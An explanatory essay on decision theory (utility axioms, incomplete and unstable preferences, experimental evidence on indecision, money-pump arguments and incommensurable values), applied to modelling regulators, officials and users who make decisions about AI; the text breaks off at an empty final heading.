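# Incomplete, unstable and persuadable preferences, and how to model people who make decisions about AI

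## What a utility function assumes about a person

Researchers and executives at artificial intelligence (AI) companies choose what to build and when to release it. Legislators and officials choose what to permit, fund or forbid. Managers choose whether their organisations will adopt an AI system, and users choose how far to rely on its output. The result of each choice depends on what the others do, so scholars often use game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices, to predict these decisions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an emerging body of such work on AI development and regulation.

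A game-theoretic model treats each person, company or government as a player with a utility function, which gives each option a single number. The player prefers the option with the higher number. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), for example, the players are regulators, AI enterprises and users. The regulators' payoff combines the benefits of regulating, its cost, and the losses from doing nothing. The users' payoff includes one deduction for relying on AI-generated information and another for ignoring something useful.

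The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, that no player would prefer to change alone. If two companies would each rather release a model early, whatever the other does, then early release by both is an equilibrium, even if both would prefer that neither did it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies the concept to AI designers who compete to serve a single user. Utility functions make such problems tractable. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a firm's utility has a single peak, so the modeller can use calculus to find its one best response.

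Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure this and that social scientists should keep to rankings. In the modern theory, the ranking comes first and the utility numbers only represent it. The ranking need not be selfish. A legislator who cares only about her constituents can have a utility function too, provided her ranking meets certain conditions.

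### Preference, indifference and gaps

A person weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when she considers A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) derives two other relations from weak preference. The person strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, when both hold.

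A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some options A and B, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. A legislator comparing a bill that protects jobs with a bill that speeds up medical research may find neither at least as good as the other. She is not indifferent, because indifference would mean judging the two bills equally good, and she has not reached that judgement.

For a finite list of options, a utility function exists exactly when the person can compare every pair and her comparisons never run in a circle. The numbers it assigns show only the order of her preferences, which is not enough for decisions under risk. Suppose one coin toss is between options numbered 2 and 4, and another is between options numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second toss's average to 5, which is now the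 higher of the two. Anyone who has to weigh a probable benefit against a possible disaster therefore needs numbers in which the size of the gaps is meaningful, as well as the order.

### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained such numbers in the 1940s by considering preferences over lotteries as well as outcomes. A lottery here is any prospect whose results have known probabilities. For example, pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Their theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms.

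Completeness requires that for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. This rules out gaps like the legislator's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that allowing such gaps might be more realistic. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms and developed a parallel theory without it. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, agree, and see no good case for completeness either as a description of people or as a standard for them.

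Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. This rules out circles, such as preferring a ban to a licence, a licence to a voluntary code, and a voluntary code to a ban. The usual defence of the axiom is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the person, that leaves them worse off by their own ranking. Someone who starts with A, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement can pay to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. They then have A again but have made three payments.

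The continuity axiom requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. This rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. An official who holds that no benefit could justify any probability of human extinction violates the axiom. Many people feel the same about gambling their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory replies that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. The axiom matters for AI because modellers put finite numbers on catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets the payoff for safely winning a race to superintelligence at 1 and lets the harm from losing control exceed it, but if that harm is finite, a player will accept a small enough risk of it in order to win.

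The independence axiom requires that if A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any probability p. Suppose an official prefers a licensing bill to a disclosure bill, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a court will strike down whichever one passes. Both bills face the same risk, so it should not change her preference. The axiom rules out valuing an outcome partly for what might have happened instead, as people do when they pay extra for certainty or care whether a procedure gave everyone a fair chance.

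### What the theorem delivers

If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that she ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries this way satisfies the axioms.

For example, an official deciding whether to release a new AI model ranks three outcomes from best to worst: a safe release now, a six-month delay, and a release that causes serious harm. With the safe release set at 10 and the harmful one at 0, the number for the delay comes from the gamble between them that she considers exactly as good as a certain delay. If that gamble has a 90 per cent chance of a safe release, the delay is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. She will then approve a release whenever she puts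 the chance of safety above 90 per cent.

The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change any of her choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. Utility is unique up to scale and zero point, so a modeller can set the value of winning at 1 without assuming anything about the player. Once two outcomes have numbers, though, every further number is a factual claim about that player that can be wrong.

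The axioms also do not make one person's utilities comparable with another's. Two officials can rank all lotteries the same way even if one regards the best outcome as a triumph and the other regards it as the least bad of a poor set. Adding a regulator's utility to a company's to find the best overall policy therefore requires a further assumption.

### Two further assumptions

The theorem concerns one ranking at one moment. A modeller who estimates a legislator's utility function in March and uses it to predict her vote in September also assumes that her preferences are stable, meaning that her ranking stays the same over time and across equivalent descriptions of the options.

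Some economists have defended stability over time as a working rule. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that fixed tastes, together with changes in prices and incomes, can explain habits, addictions, fashions and the effects of advertising, all of which look like changes of taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, this may not cover every case, because formal models in which only information changes can produce only certain kinds of preference change. Models of people's decisions about AI still often follow the rule. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users adjust how closely they monitor an AI system as they gain experience of it, but their payoffs come from a fixed table.

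Stability across descriptions is harder to state precisely, because people encounter options as descriptions. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) start from this point in *Constructive Decision Theory*. A filter that stops 95 of every 100 harmful requests also lets 5 through, but a manager who has not made the connection may treat the two descriptions as different products, and the logic of preference does not require her to rank them equally. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) count an attraction to A over B as a preference only if it persists over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. On that definition, anyone who wavers has incomplete preferences. It is more useful here to separate instability from incompleteness, because a person who holds one firm ranking in March and another in September has a complete ranking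 on both dates.

Applied models also assume that the ranking depends only on outcomes, not on how an outcome came about or what else was on offer. Ordinary politeness can violate this assumption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl when the alternative is nothing, but takes the apple if there is also an orange. The philosopher John Broome answers such puzzles by describing the options more fully, so that "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking one of two pieces" become different outcomes. A modeller can do the same for an official who accepts a rule after a public hearing but rejects the identical rule without one. Each redescription makes the model harder to contradict, and if any change of context may count as a new outcome, no pattern of choice can contradict the model and it predicts nothing.

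### Reading preferences off choices

Modellers can seldom ask a legislator about lotteries, so they infer her ranking from what she does. Economists call this method revealed preference. In its simplest form, it ranks A at least as high as B if she ever chose A when B was available. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the approach in 1938, hoped to define preference through choice and do without mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but they routinely infer preferences from choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that machine-learning researchers make the same inference when they fit a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, to human behaviour or to people's stated comparisons.

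A single choice cannot show whether a person's preferences are incomplete. A commissioner who must vote yes or no on a licence, and votes yes, may have preferred yes, thought the two answers equally good and picked one, or been unable to compare them and voted because the deadline had arrived. The record is the same in each case. If preference is defined as choice, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to choose always chooses something.

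Observing more choices can help distinguish indifference from indecision. An indifferent commissioner should switch as soon as the other answer becomes slightly more attractive, but an undecided one may not. Under the standard consistency condition on choices, a person who picks A from one menu containing B cannot pick B and reject A from another menu containing both. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that with a weaker condition, combined with some other standard postulates, an observer may be able to tell whether a person is indifferent or undecided.

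### Tastes, beliefs and decision rules

Choices also depend on what people expect. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but a regulator is not given the probability that a new model is safe. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cover situations like hers. He distinguished outcomes, which people care about, from states of the world, which they are uncertain about. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his longer list of axioms acts as if she had a utility function for the outcomes and a probability for each state. The utilities represent her tastes, meaning how much each outcome matters to her, and the probabilities represent her beliefs. A decision rule is the procedure for turning tastes and beliefs into a choice. In Savage's theory, the rule is to maximise expected utility.

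The official in the earlier example assigns a utility of 10 to a safe release, 9 to delay and 0 to a release that harms the public. She thinks the model has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, so release is worth 9.5 to her and she votes for it. A month later she votes for delay. New test results may have lowered her estimate to 85 per cent, which reduces the value of release to 8.5 through a change in her beliefs but not her tastes. Or her estimate may still be 95 per cent, but she now minds harm to the public more and gives it a utility of −20 on the same scale. Release is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, which is also 8.5. It may also be that neither her beliefs nor her tastes have changed, and that she responded to the wording, because the first ballot paper mentioned a 95 per cent chance of safety and the second a 5 per cent chance of harm. Expected utility theory cannot account for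 that response, since it assumes that her choice depends only on her beliefs and utilities.

"Giving risk more weight" could mean a change in the official's tastes or in her decision rule. She might keep her utilities the same and switch to the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. She would then choose delay at any probability of harm above zero. Under the expected-utility rule, with harm at −20, she would still approve a model she thought 97 per cent safe.

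Many applied models add noise to the rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that in the version most common in machine learning, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The official who values release at 9.5 and delay at 9 votes for release about 62 per cent of the time when β is 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 10. In such a model, a reversed vote may be due to chance alone.

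These explanations fit the same two votes but differ on what would win back the official's vote. If she had lowered her estimate to 85 per cent, better test results would win it back as soon as they raised her estimate above 90. If she now counts harm at −20, they would have to raise her estimate to nearly 97. If the wording changed her vote, she needs no new evidence about the model, and redrafting the ballot paper might be enough.

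## When a person cannot rank two options

Suppose a regulator must choose between two draft rules for AI systems. Rule X requires long testing before release, and scores 8 out of 10 for safety and 3 for public access. Rule Y allows earlier release, and scores 3 for safety and 8 for access. The regulator thinks safety deserves between 0.4 and 0.6 of the weight, with access getting the rest, but she has no reason to favour any particular weight in that range.

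If she puts 0.4 on safety, X is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 and Y is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6. If she puts 0.6 on safety, X is worth 6 and Y is worth 5. Her preferences are incomplete because she doesn't prefer either rule and isn't indifferent between them. Neither rule is worth more at every weight she considers reasonable, and the two are worth the same only at a weight of 0.5.

### The small-improvement test

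A small improvement to one option can show whether a person is indifferent or has a gap in her ranking. Suppose a better testing method raises the safety score of X from 8 to 8.5. The improved rule, X+, beats X at every weight. If the regulator were indifferent between X and Y, transitivity would require her to prefer X+ to Y. But at a weight of 0.4, X+ is worth 5.2 and Y is worth 6, so she still cannot rank them. Even a perfect safety score would raise X only to 5.8 at that weight. With safety left at 8, raising X's access score from 3 to about 4.7 would make it win throughout her range.

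In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Johan Gustafsson considers someone who does not want to judge a career in law at least as good as one playing the clarinet, or the reverse. A slightly higher salary in law would probably not change this. Gustafsson distinguishes between the person having incomplete preferences and having a complete but indeterminate ranking, which means there is no fact about which of several rankings is theirs.

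The small-improvement test can mislead when people cannot perceive small differences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and she is still indifferent when the one lump is replaced by three. The test therefore implies that she cannot compare one lump with two, although she can compare every pair. It gives the wrong result because it assumes that indifference is transitive, and hers is not.

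### Many utility functions, or many probabilities

Each weight the regulator accepts gives her one utility function, and she prefers an option only when these functions agree. This is a multi-utility representation. For lotteries p and q, where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities they give to outcome x, and a set U of utility functions, the rule is:

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

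If U has only one member, the model is ordinary expected utility. If two members of U rank two lotteries in opposite orders, the person cannot rank those lotteries. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, trace the approach to Aumann's 1962 paper, which Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended and clarified in 2004.

The economist Truman Bewley instead attributed a person's inability to rank some options to her beliefs. In his model she has one utility function but a set Π of probability estimates, and she ranks A at least as high as B only if A has at least as much expected utility on every estimate in Π. Bewley added the rule that when the estimates disagree, she keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better on all of them.

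Under the status-quo rule, a regulator's decision can depend on whether a company has already released its model, even if her tastes and beliefs are the same in both cases. Suppose the official from the earlier example, who values a safe release at 10, delay at 9 and a harmful release at 0, now thinks the chance of safety is between 85 and 95 per cent. Release is worth between 8.5 and 9.5 to her, so she cannot rank it against delay. If the company has not yet released the model, she keeps it off the market. If the company has already released it, and withdrawing it would also be worth 9, she leaves it on the market.

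### What people do when they can decline to choose

To find gaps in people's preferences, an experimenter has to give them a way to express those gaps. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) had students in Maastricht make 21 choices between two urns, each of which paid €15 if a ball of the student's chosen colour came out. Urn A's contents were known, and its chance of winning fell from 100 per cent to zero in steps of five points across the choices. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Students could also tick a box to say they were indifferent, and a fair random device then picked the urn.

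A student with a single estimate for Urn B should tick the box at most once, where the known chance in Urn A matches that estimate. A student whose estimates run from 33 to 47 per cent cannot rank the urns when Urn A offers 35, 40 or 45 per cent, and may tick it all three times. Cettolin and Riedl dropped students who had picked a plainly worse option in the first or last row, which left 35 of the original 55. Of these, 48 per cent ticked the box at least twice, mostly in consecutive rows. The sample is small, though the results for all 55 were similar. When a further experiment raised Urn B's prize to €20, students ticked the box at higher winning chances in Urn A, as the theory predicts.

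Nielsen and Rigotti let people say that they did not know which of two gambles they preferred. Their study had more than 1,300 online subjects, and the gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb on a future date. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. The researchers estimated each subject's preferences from her answers, used those estimates to predict her choice in a question she never saw, and paid her according to the predicted choice. This gave her a reason to skip any comparison she was unsure of. In the main sample, 39 per cent of subjects said at least once that they did not know which gamble they preferred, but they did so in only about 7 per cent of their comparisons. Across the whole sample, the figure was about 3 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, 76 per cent of subjects said at least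 once that they did not know.

The same subjects also made these comparisons without the option of abstaining, and 95 per cent of them reversed at least one strict preference they had stated when they could abstain. Nielsen and Rigotti count such reversals as indirect signs of incompleteness, and so find some sign of it in 98 per cent of subjects. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because one careless answer is enough to include someone. It does have some support, because the comparisons that produced the most reversals were also the ones that other subjects most often said they could not rank.

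The two studies seem to point to different causes. Cettolin and Riedl's urns paid the same prize, so any difficulty in comparing them came from beliefs about Urn B. Nielsen and Rigotti found that subjects who were certain of their beliefs reported gaps almost as often as those who were not (36 against 43 per cent), and that announcing the probabilities made little difference. They conclude that people were mainly unsure of their tastes, in this case how much risk they wanted to take. Both findings can be true, since tastes could matter much only in the second study's choices. Better test results may help a regulator who is unsure how dangerous a model is, but she will still have to decide how to weigh safety against access.

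In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed subjects in St Andrews 26 menus of two to five headsets each. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could defer at the risk of a small fee. In the group that could defer, 71 per cent never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 per cent of those forced to choose. Part of that difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Once Costa-Gomes and colleagues allowed for how often random choices would pass the same test, the group that could defer scored 0.61 and the other group 0.57.

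Being free to defer mainly made indecisive people more consistent. Of those in the top third on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, 47 per cent were consistent when forced to choose and 78 per cent when free to defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent.

### Mistakes, ties and learning

Cettolin and Riedl replaced Urn B with a guaranteed €7.50 to test whether people tick "indifferent" carelessly, or whenever two options seem close. Some decisions were still close, but 90 per cent of the students now ticked the box no more than once. In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), they also rule out intransitive indifference, the pattern in the sugar example.

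Genuine ties are common, however, and could explain many of the reversals that Nielsen and Rigotti counted. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 subjects pick as many gift cards as they liked from each menu, with incentives not to include any they thought inferior. The choices of 100 subjects came close to maximising some utility function, and 83 per cent of those subjects were indifferent between at least one pair of cards.

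People may also work out what they want as they choose. In the headset experiment, the odds that a subject who was forced to choose would make an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu. Leaving out everyone's first five choices cut the difference between the groups from 14 percentage points to 8. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback. By the last round, 57.5 per cent behaved like utility maximisers, nearly twice the proportion in the first. Subjects rarely deferred, but they did so about as often at the end as at the beginning, mainly on the harder menus. Learning therefore explains some inconsistency, but there is less evidence that it removes hesitation.

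### Randomising and hedging

Some people may like leaving a choice to chance. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that when Cettolin and Riedl later charged a small fee for the random device, about half of those who had used it repeatedly were never willing to pay, and about a third always were. The behaviour of that third is consistent with a taste for randomising.

Hedging is harder to rule out. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from Urn B, which gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contains. She may therefore prefer the coin toss to either bet even if her preferences are complete.

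In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) devised a method to separate hedging from incompleteness. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and offered 30 Canadian dollars for a successful bet on which was larger. For each pair, a student answered three questions. In two of them, she gave the chance of winning that would make an ordinary lottery worth as much as a bet on the left shape, and as a bet on the right one. She could give a range instead of a single number. If the chance of winning in the lottery she was then offered fell inside her range, a coin toss decided whether she got the lottery or the bet. In the remaining question, she chose a bet on one shape or a mixture of the two bets.

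A student who gives the range 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes has asked for a coin toss between the left bet and a lottery with a 0.55 chance of winning, when she could have had that lottery outright. If her preferences are complete, she must think the toss at least as good as the lottery, since otherwise she would have lowered the top of her range. The same applies to the right bet. If she also likes hedging, she should think an even mixture of the two tosses at least as good as the lottery. But one of the shapes must be larger, so the bets in that mixture win half the time, and the overall chance of winning is ½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.525. She would have to think a 0.525 chance of $30 at least as good as a 0.55 chance. A student with incomplete preferences avoids this contradiction, because she can ask for the toss without judging it at least as good as the lottery.

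In 53 per cent of rounds, the students' answers fitted ordinary expected utility with a single probability estimate. Students gave a range in 41 per cent of rounds, and their answers in 43 per cent of those rounds contradicted even a very broad class of complete preferences that allows for hedging. For 73 per cent of students, there was at least one round that this class could not explain. The figure was still 63 per cent among those who did well on a quiz about the rules, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason.

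When students chose to mix the two bets, indifference could explain 32 per cent of cases and hedging another 38 per cent. Neither could explain the remaining 30 per cent. Halevy and colleagues treat that figure as the minimum share of cases due to incomplete preferences, because people with incomplete preferences can also give answers that happen to fit a complete ranking. Bewley's model, adapted so that people randomise when they cannot rank the bets, fitted the ranges much better on average than the standard models that use several probability estimates and assume a complete ranking. However, the experiment was not designed to test the adapted model.

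One comparison resembles the regulator's problem. Students were about equally good at picking the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles when the areas were almost the same. They treated 50 per cent of the square pairs as an even bet and gave a range for 32 per cent. For the rectangles, where they had to combine two lengths, they treated 18 per cent as an even bet and gave a range for 54 per cent. Having to compare more than one dimension seems to leave people unable to rank options that they would otherwise treat as tied.

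Aversion to unknown odds explains much behaviour without assuming incomplete preferences. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed how 154 people divided a budget among three assets without knowing the odds on two of them. Expected utility fitted 28.6 per cent of subjects to within a tenth of their budget. Using the better-fitting of two more flexible models for each person, both of which also assume complete preferences, raised this to 50 per cent. Subjects had to pick a portfolio every time, so the study could not show whether any of them were unable to rank the alternatives.

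### People always choose in the end

Defenders of completeness can point out that the regulator will eventually sign one rule or the other, and that a modeller only needs to predict which. This defence is reasonable for simple decisions. Nielsen and Rigotti themselves conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes quite well when people cannot rank the options in as few as 3 per cent of comparisons.

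Gustafsson defends completeness differently, by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. On this view, a person can have complete preferences without a ready-made opinion about every pair of rules, just as a calculator can work out sums without storing the answers. But the regulator has already compared X with Y without reaching a ranking. The experiments suggest that this also happens to real people who are trying to rank options. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects took longest over the pairs they said they could not rank.

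A modeller who uses a single weight to represent preferences the regulator has not settled also gets predictions that those preferences do not support. If the regulator signs X, a weight of 0.55 on safety fits her choice. That weight also implies that she would still sign X if Y's access score rose from 8 to 8.5, and that a minister who imposed Y would make her worse off. She has made neither judgement. The same problem can arise in data used to train AI when a rater must pick one of two answers she cannot rank.

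### The money pump

Some argue that people ought not to have such gaps, because others could exploit them. Suppose the regulator has X+, the improved version of X. Someone offers her Y in exchange, and she agrees because she does not think Y is worse. They then offer her the original X for Y, and she agrees for the same reason. She now has X, which is worse than X+ at every weight she accepts.

This is weaker than the money pump against circular preferences, where the victim wants to make every trade. The regulator has no particular reason to make either of these, and could refuse. Gustafsson therefore constructs a version in which caution compels her to lose. She begins with X and receives these offers in turn, each of which ends the series if she accepts:

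1. a slightly worse version of X
2. a still worse version of X
3. Y
4. a slightly worse version of Y

If she refuses them all, she keeps X. At the last offer she could go either way, since she cannot rank X against the worse version of Y. Refusing Y at the third offer therefore risks leaving her with a worse Y and cannot get her anything she prefers to Y, so a cautious person accepts Y. At the second offer, she expects to accept Y later if she refuses, so she is choosing between a much worse X and Y. She cannot rank these either, so she might take the much worse X. To avoid that risk, she accepts the slightly worse X at the first offer, although she could have kept X itself.

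The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the conclusions of such arguments are not theorems, because they rest on further assumptions that one can reject. He proposes a policy under which a person never chooses an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up X+ for Y, the regulator refuses to swap Y for X, which does not go against her preferences because she never ranked X above Y. The policy also protects her from the longer series. Once she has refused Y she will not accept a worse Y, so she can safely refuse every offer. Much of the disagreement is over whether only the options still ahead of her should matter, as Gustafsson's argument assumes, or whether she may also take account of what she has already refused, as Thornley allows.

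Jeremy Gillen, who works on AI alignment, argued that a person following Thornley's approach would still do better to complete her preferences. He and Thornley were discussing advanced artificial agents, but the reasoning also applies to a regulator. Suppose she can keep X, or swap it for Y and then choose between Y and X+. If she sometimes keeps X, she could commit in advance to end up with X+ in those cases, leaving her chance of Y the same. She would gain without losing anything, and making the commitment amounts to completing her preferences. Thornley replied that someone who looks ahead will see that X+ is available and never keep X, so the commitment would gain her nothing. Gillen accepted that his argument worked only against someone who sometimes keeps X, and that he had been wrong to think Thornley's rule allowed this.

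Gillen also objects to the formal defence of incomplete preferences in Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen's agent picks a plan that no other available plan beats and then sticks to it. Gillen points out that, from then on, nobody could distinguish its behaviour from that of an agent with complete preferences. Petersen answers that the agent could have picked a different plan at the start. That difference matters for predicting the regulator. A complete ranking with no ties would determine which plan she adopts, but her ranking leaves several open, and her choice among them may depend on a deadline or on which rule is already in force.

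## Values that share no common scale

The regulator choosing between Rule X and Rule Y could score each rule on safety and on public access, but she had no set rate for trading one against the other. Many decisions about AI have this form. A government that lets companies publish their most capable models in full gives people more liberty and scientists more knowledge, but it may give up some safety and some advantage over rival states. Liberty and national power have no common unit, so people who agree about every likely effect of the policy can still disagree about how to weigh those effects.

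### No common measure and no ranking

Values are incommensurable if no common scale measures them. Options are incomparable if no statement of how they rank, such as "A is better" or "they are equally good", is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces incommensurability to Greek geometry. The Greeks, who had no irrational numbers, could rank a square's diagonal as longer than its side, but without a common unit they could not state exactly how much longer.

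Two options can sometimes be ranked even when no common unit measures their values. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) gives the example of an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement. No unit measures what each adds to a person's well-being, yet the achievement plainly adds more. An official likewise needs no exchange rate between convenience and life to reject a product that saves its users a few seconds but will probably kill someone. Incommensurable values leave gaps in a ranking only when neither option has such an overwhelming advantage.

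Two options can also be comparable in one respect but not in another. For example, a minister may know which of two AI bills costs less but be unable to say which is better for the country.

### Raz, Broome and Chang

Chang argues that a person can be unable to rank two options even when she isn't missing any information. In her example, a diner chooses between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to her. The diner has tasted both and is the authority on how they taste to her, so no missing fact would settle the choice, yet she finds neither better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it better than the sorbet, so by the small-improvement test the original desserts were not equally good.

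The philosopher Joseph Raz, who devised the example of choosing between law and the clarinet, held that such options are incomparable. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) states this view as the claim that it is false that A is better than B, false that A is worse, and false that they are equally good. Which option a person may choose then depends on the standard for a justified choice. If she must pick something at least as good as every alternative, neither option qualifies. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, under which she may pick any option unless an alternative is better, so both qualify.

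Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues that comparisons between values with no common scale are vague, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Suppose a government must either preserve a rainforest or open it to business. Opening it is better if the economic benefit is enormous, and preserving it is better if the benefit is tiny. For some range of benefits in between, neither option seems better. On Raz's account, it is definitely false throughout this range that opening the forest is better.

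Broome argues that such a zone would need sharp edges, so that one more dollar of benefit could suddenly make opening the forest better. His argument rests on his "collapsing principle", under which A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A and not false that A is better than B. He imagines awarding a prize to the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater and not false that Exe is, the prize should obviously go to Exe. A blurred upper edge would contain cases where it is false that preserving the forest is better and neither true nor false that opening it is better. By the principle, opening the forest would be better in those cases, so the edge would be sharp. Broome finds it more plausible that the whole zone is vague.

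Several philosophers have offered counterexamples to the collapsing principle. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends Broome's conclusion without relying on that principle, arguing that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about these cases. Broome suggests that tossing a coin, or some other procedure, may be the right way to choose inside the zone. Chang objects that if it were merely indeterminate what one should do, any arbitrary way of deciding would be rational, and hard choices would not be hard.

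Chang herself thinks the options are comparable, because two options can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equally good. To show this, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She starts with a sculptor so poor that Mozart is clearly more creative, then imagines slightly better sculptors until she reaches one as good as Michelangelo. She thinks no such small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if he was comparable before it, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Neither is more creative, and their talents are too different to be equal, so they are on a par. Critics doubt the argument with good reason, because similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one removes.

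Chang says that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason to choose one by committing herself to it. A minister might resolve that her government will stand for open science, and her commitment would then give her a reason to publish. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that someone who picks pie over sorbet need not think the pie is at least as good, because she may think the two are on a par.

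These philosophers did not set out to predict behaviour, but their accounts suggest different patterns if the minister faces the choice again after a small improvement to the option she rejected. If the options are incomparable, as Raz held, she could choose either option both times. If she has committed herself as Chang describes, she should keep to her first choice. If Broome is right, her choice depends largely on the procedure she uses to settle vague cases, and a new minister could adopt a different one.

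### Refusing to name a price

Raz also considered someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would find the offer insulting. Raz argued that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have a companion. He thought that someone who chose the money would be choosing a different kind of life, not acting irrationally, so he did not think companionship was worth more than money.

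Psychologists have studied similar refusals. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones, and proposes that they come from rules about what people may do. According to *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000), people who hold such a value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. They also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

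In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react when someone else considers a taboo trade-off, which exchanges a sacred value for money, or a tragic trade-off, which is a choice between two sacred values. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages care at a large hospital. In the taboo versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on needs such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic versions, he had one liver for two dying boys. The versions also differed in whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and in whether he saved Johnny. The researchers combined participants' ratings of his decision into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

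Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when Robert thought for a long time and then spent the money on the hospital's other needs. When he saved Johnny, outrage was also higher if he deliberated (3.43) than if he decided quickly (1.51). The effect reversed in the tragic versions, where he had to choose between the boys. Outrage there averaged 3.18 when he thought for a long time and 4.37 when he chose quickly.

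Communities differ in what they consider taboo. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, liberal, conservative and socialist students objected strongly to selling things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights, while libertarians hardly minded. There were only 12 libertarians, but the difference was large.

An official who compares deaths from an AI system with its profits risks condemnation for making the comparison, even if she then puts safety first. She therefore has a reason to keep any exchange rate between lives and profits to herself, so her refusal to name one is weak evidence that she has none. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

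Refusing a trade also differs from being unable to rank the options. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* describes people with protected values as unwilling, rather than unable, to make trade-offs. Someone who would never let a child die to save money ranks those options clearly. A modeller who represents her as undecided would expect her to waver over a choice she finds easy.

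### Weights, priorities and constraints

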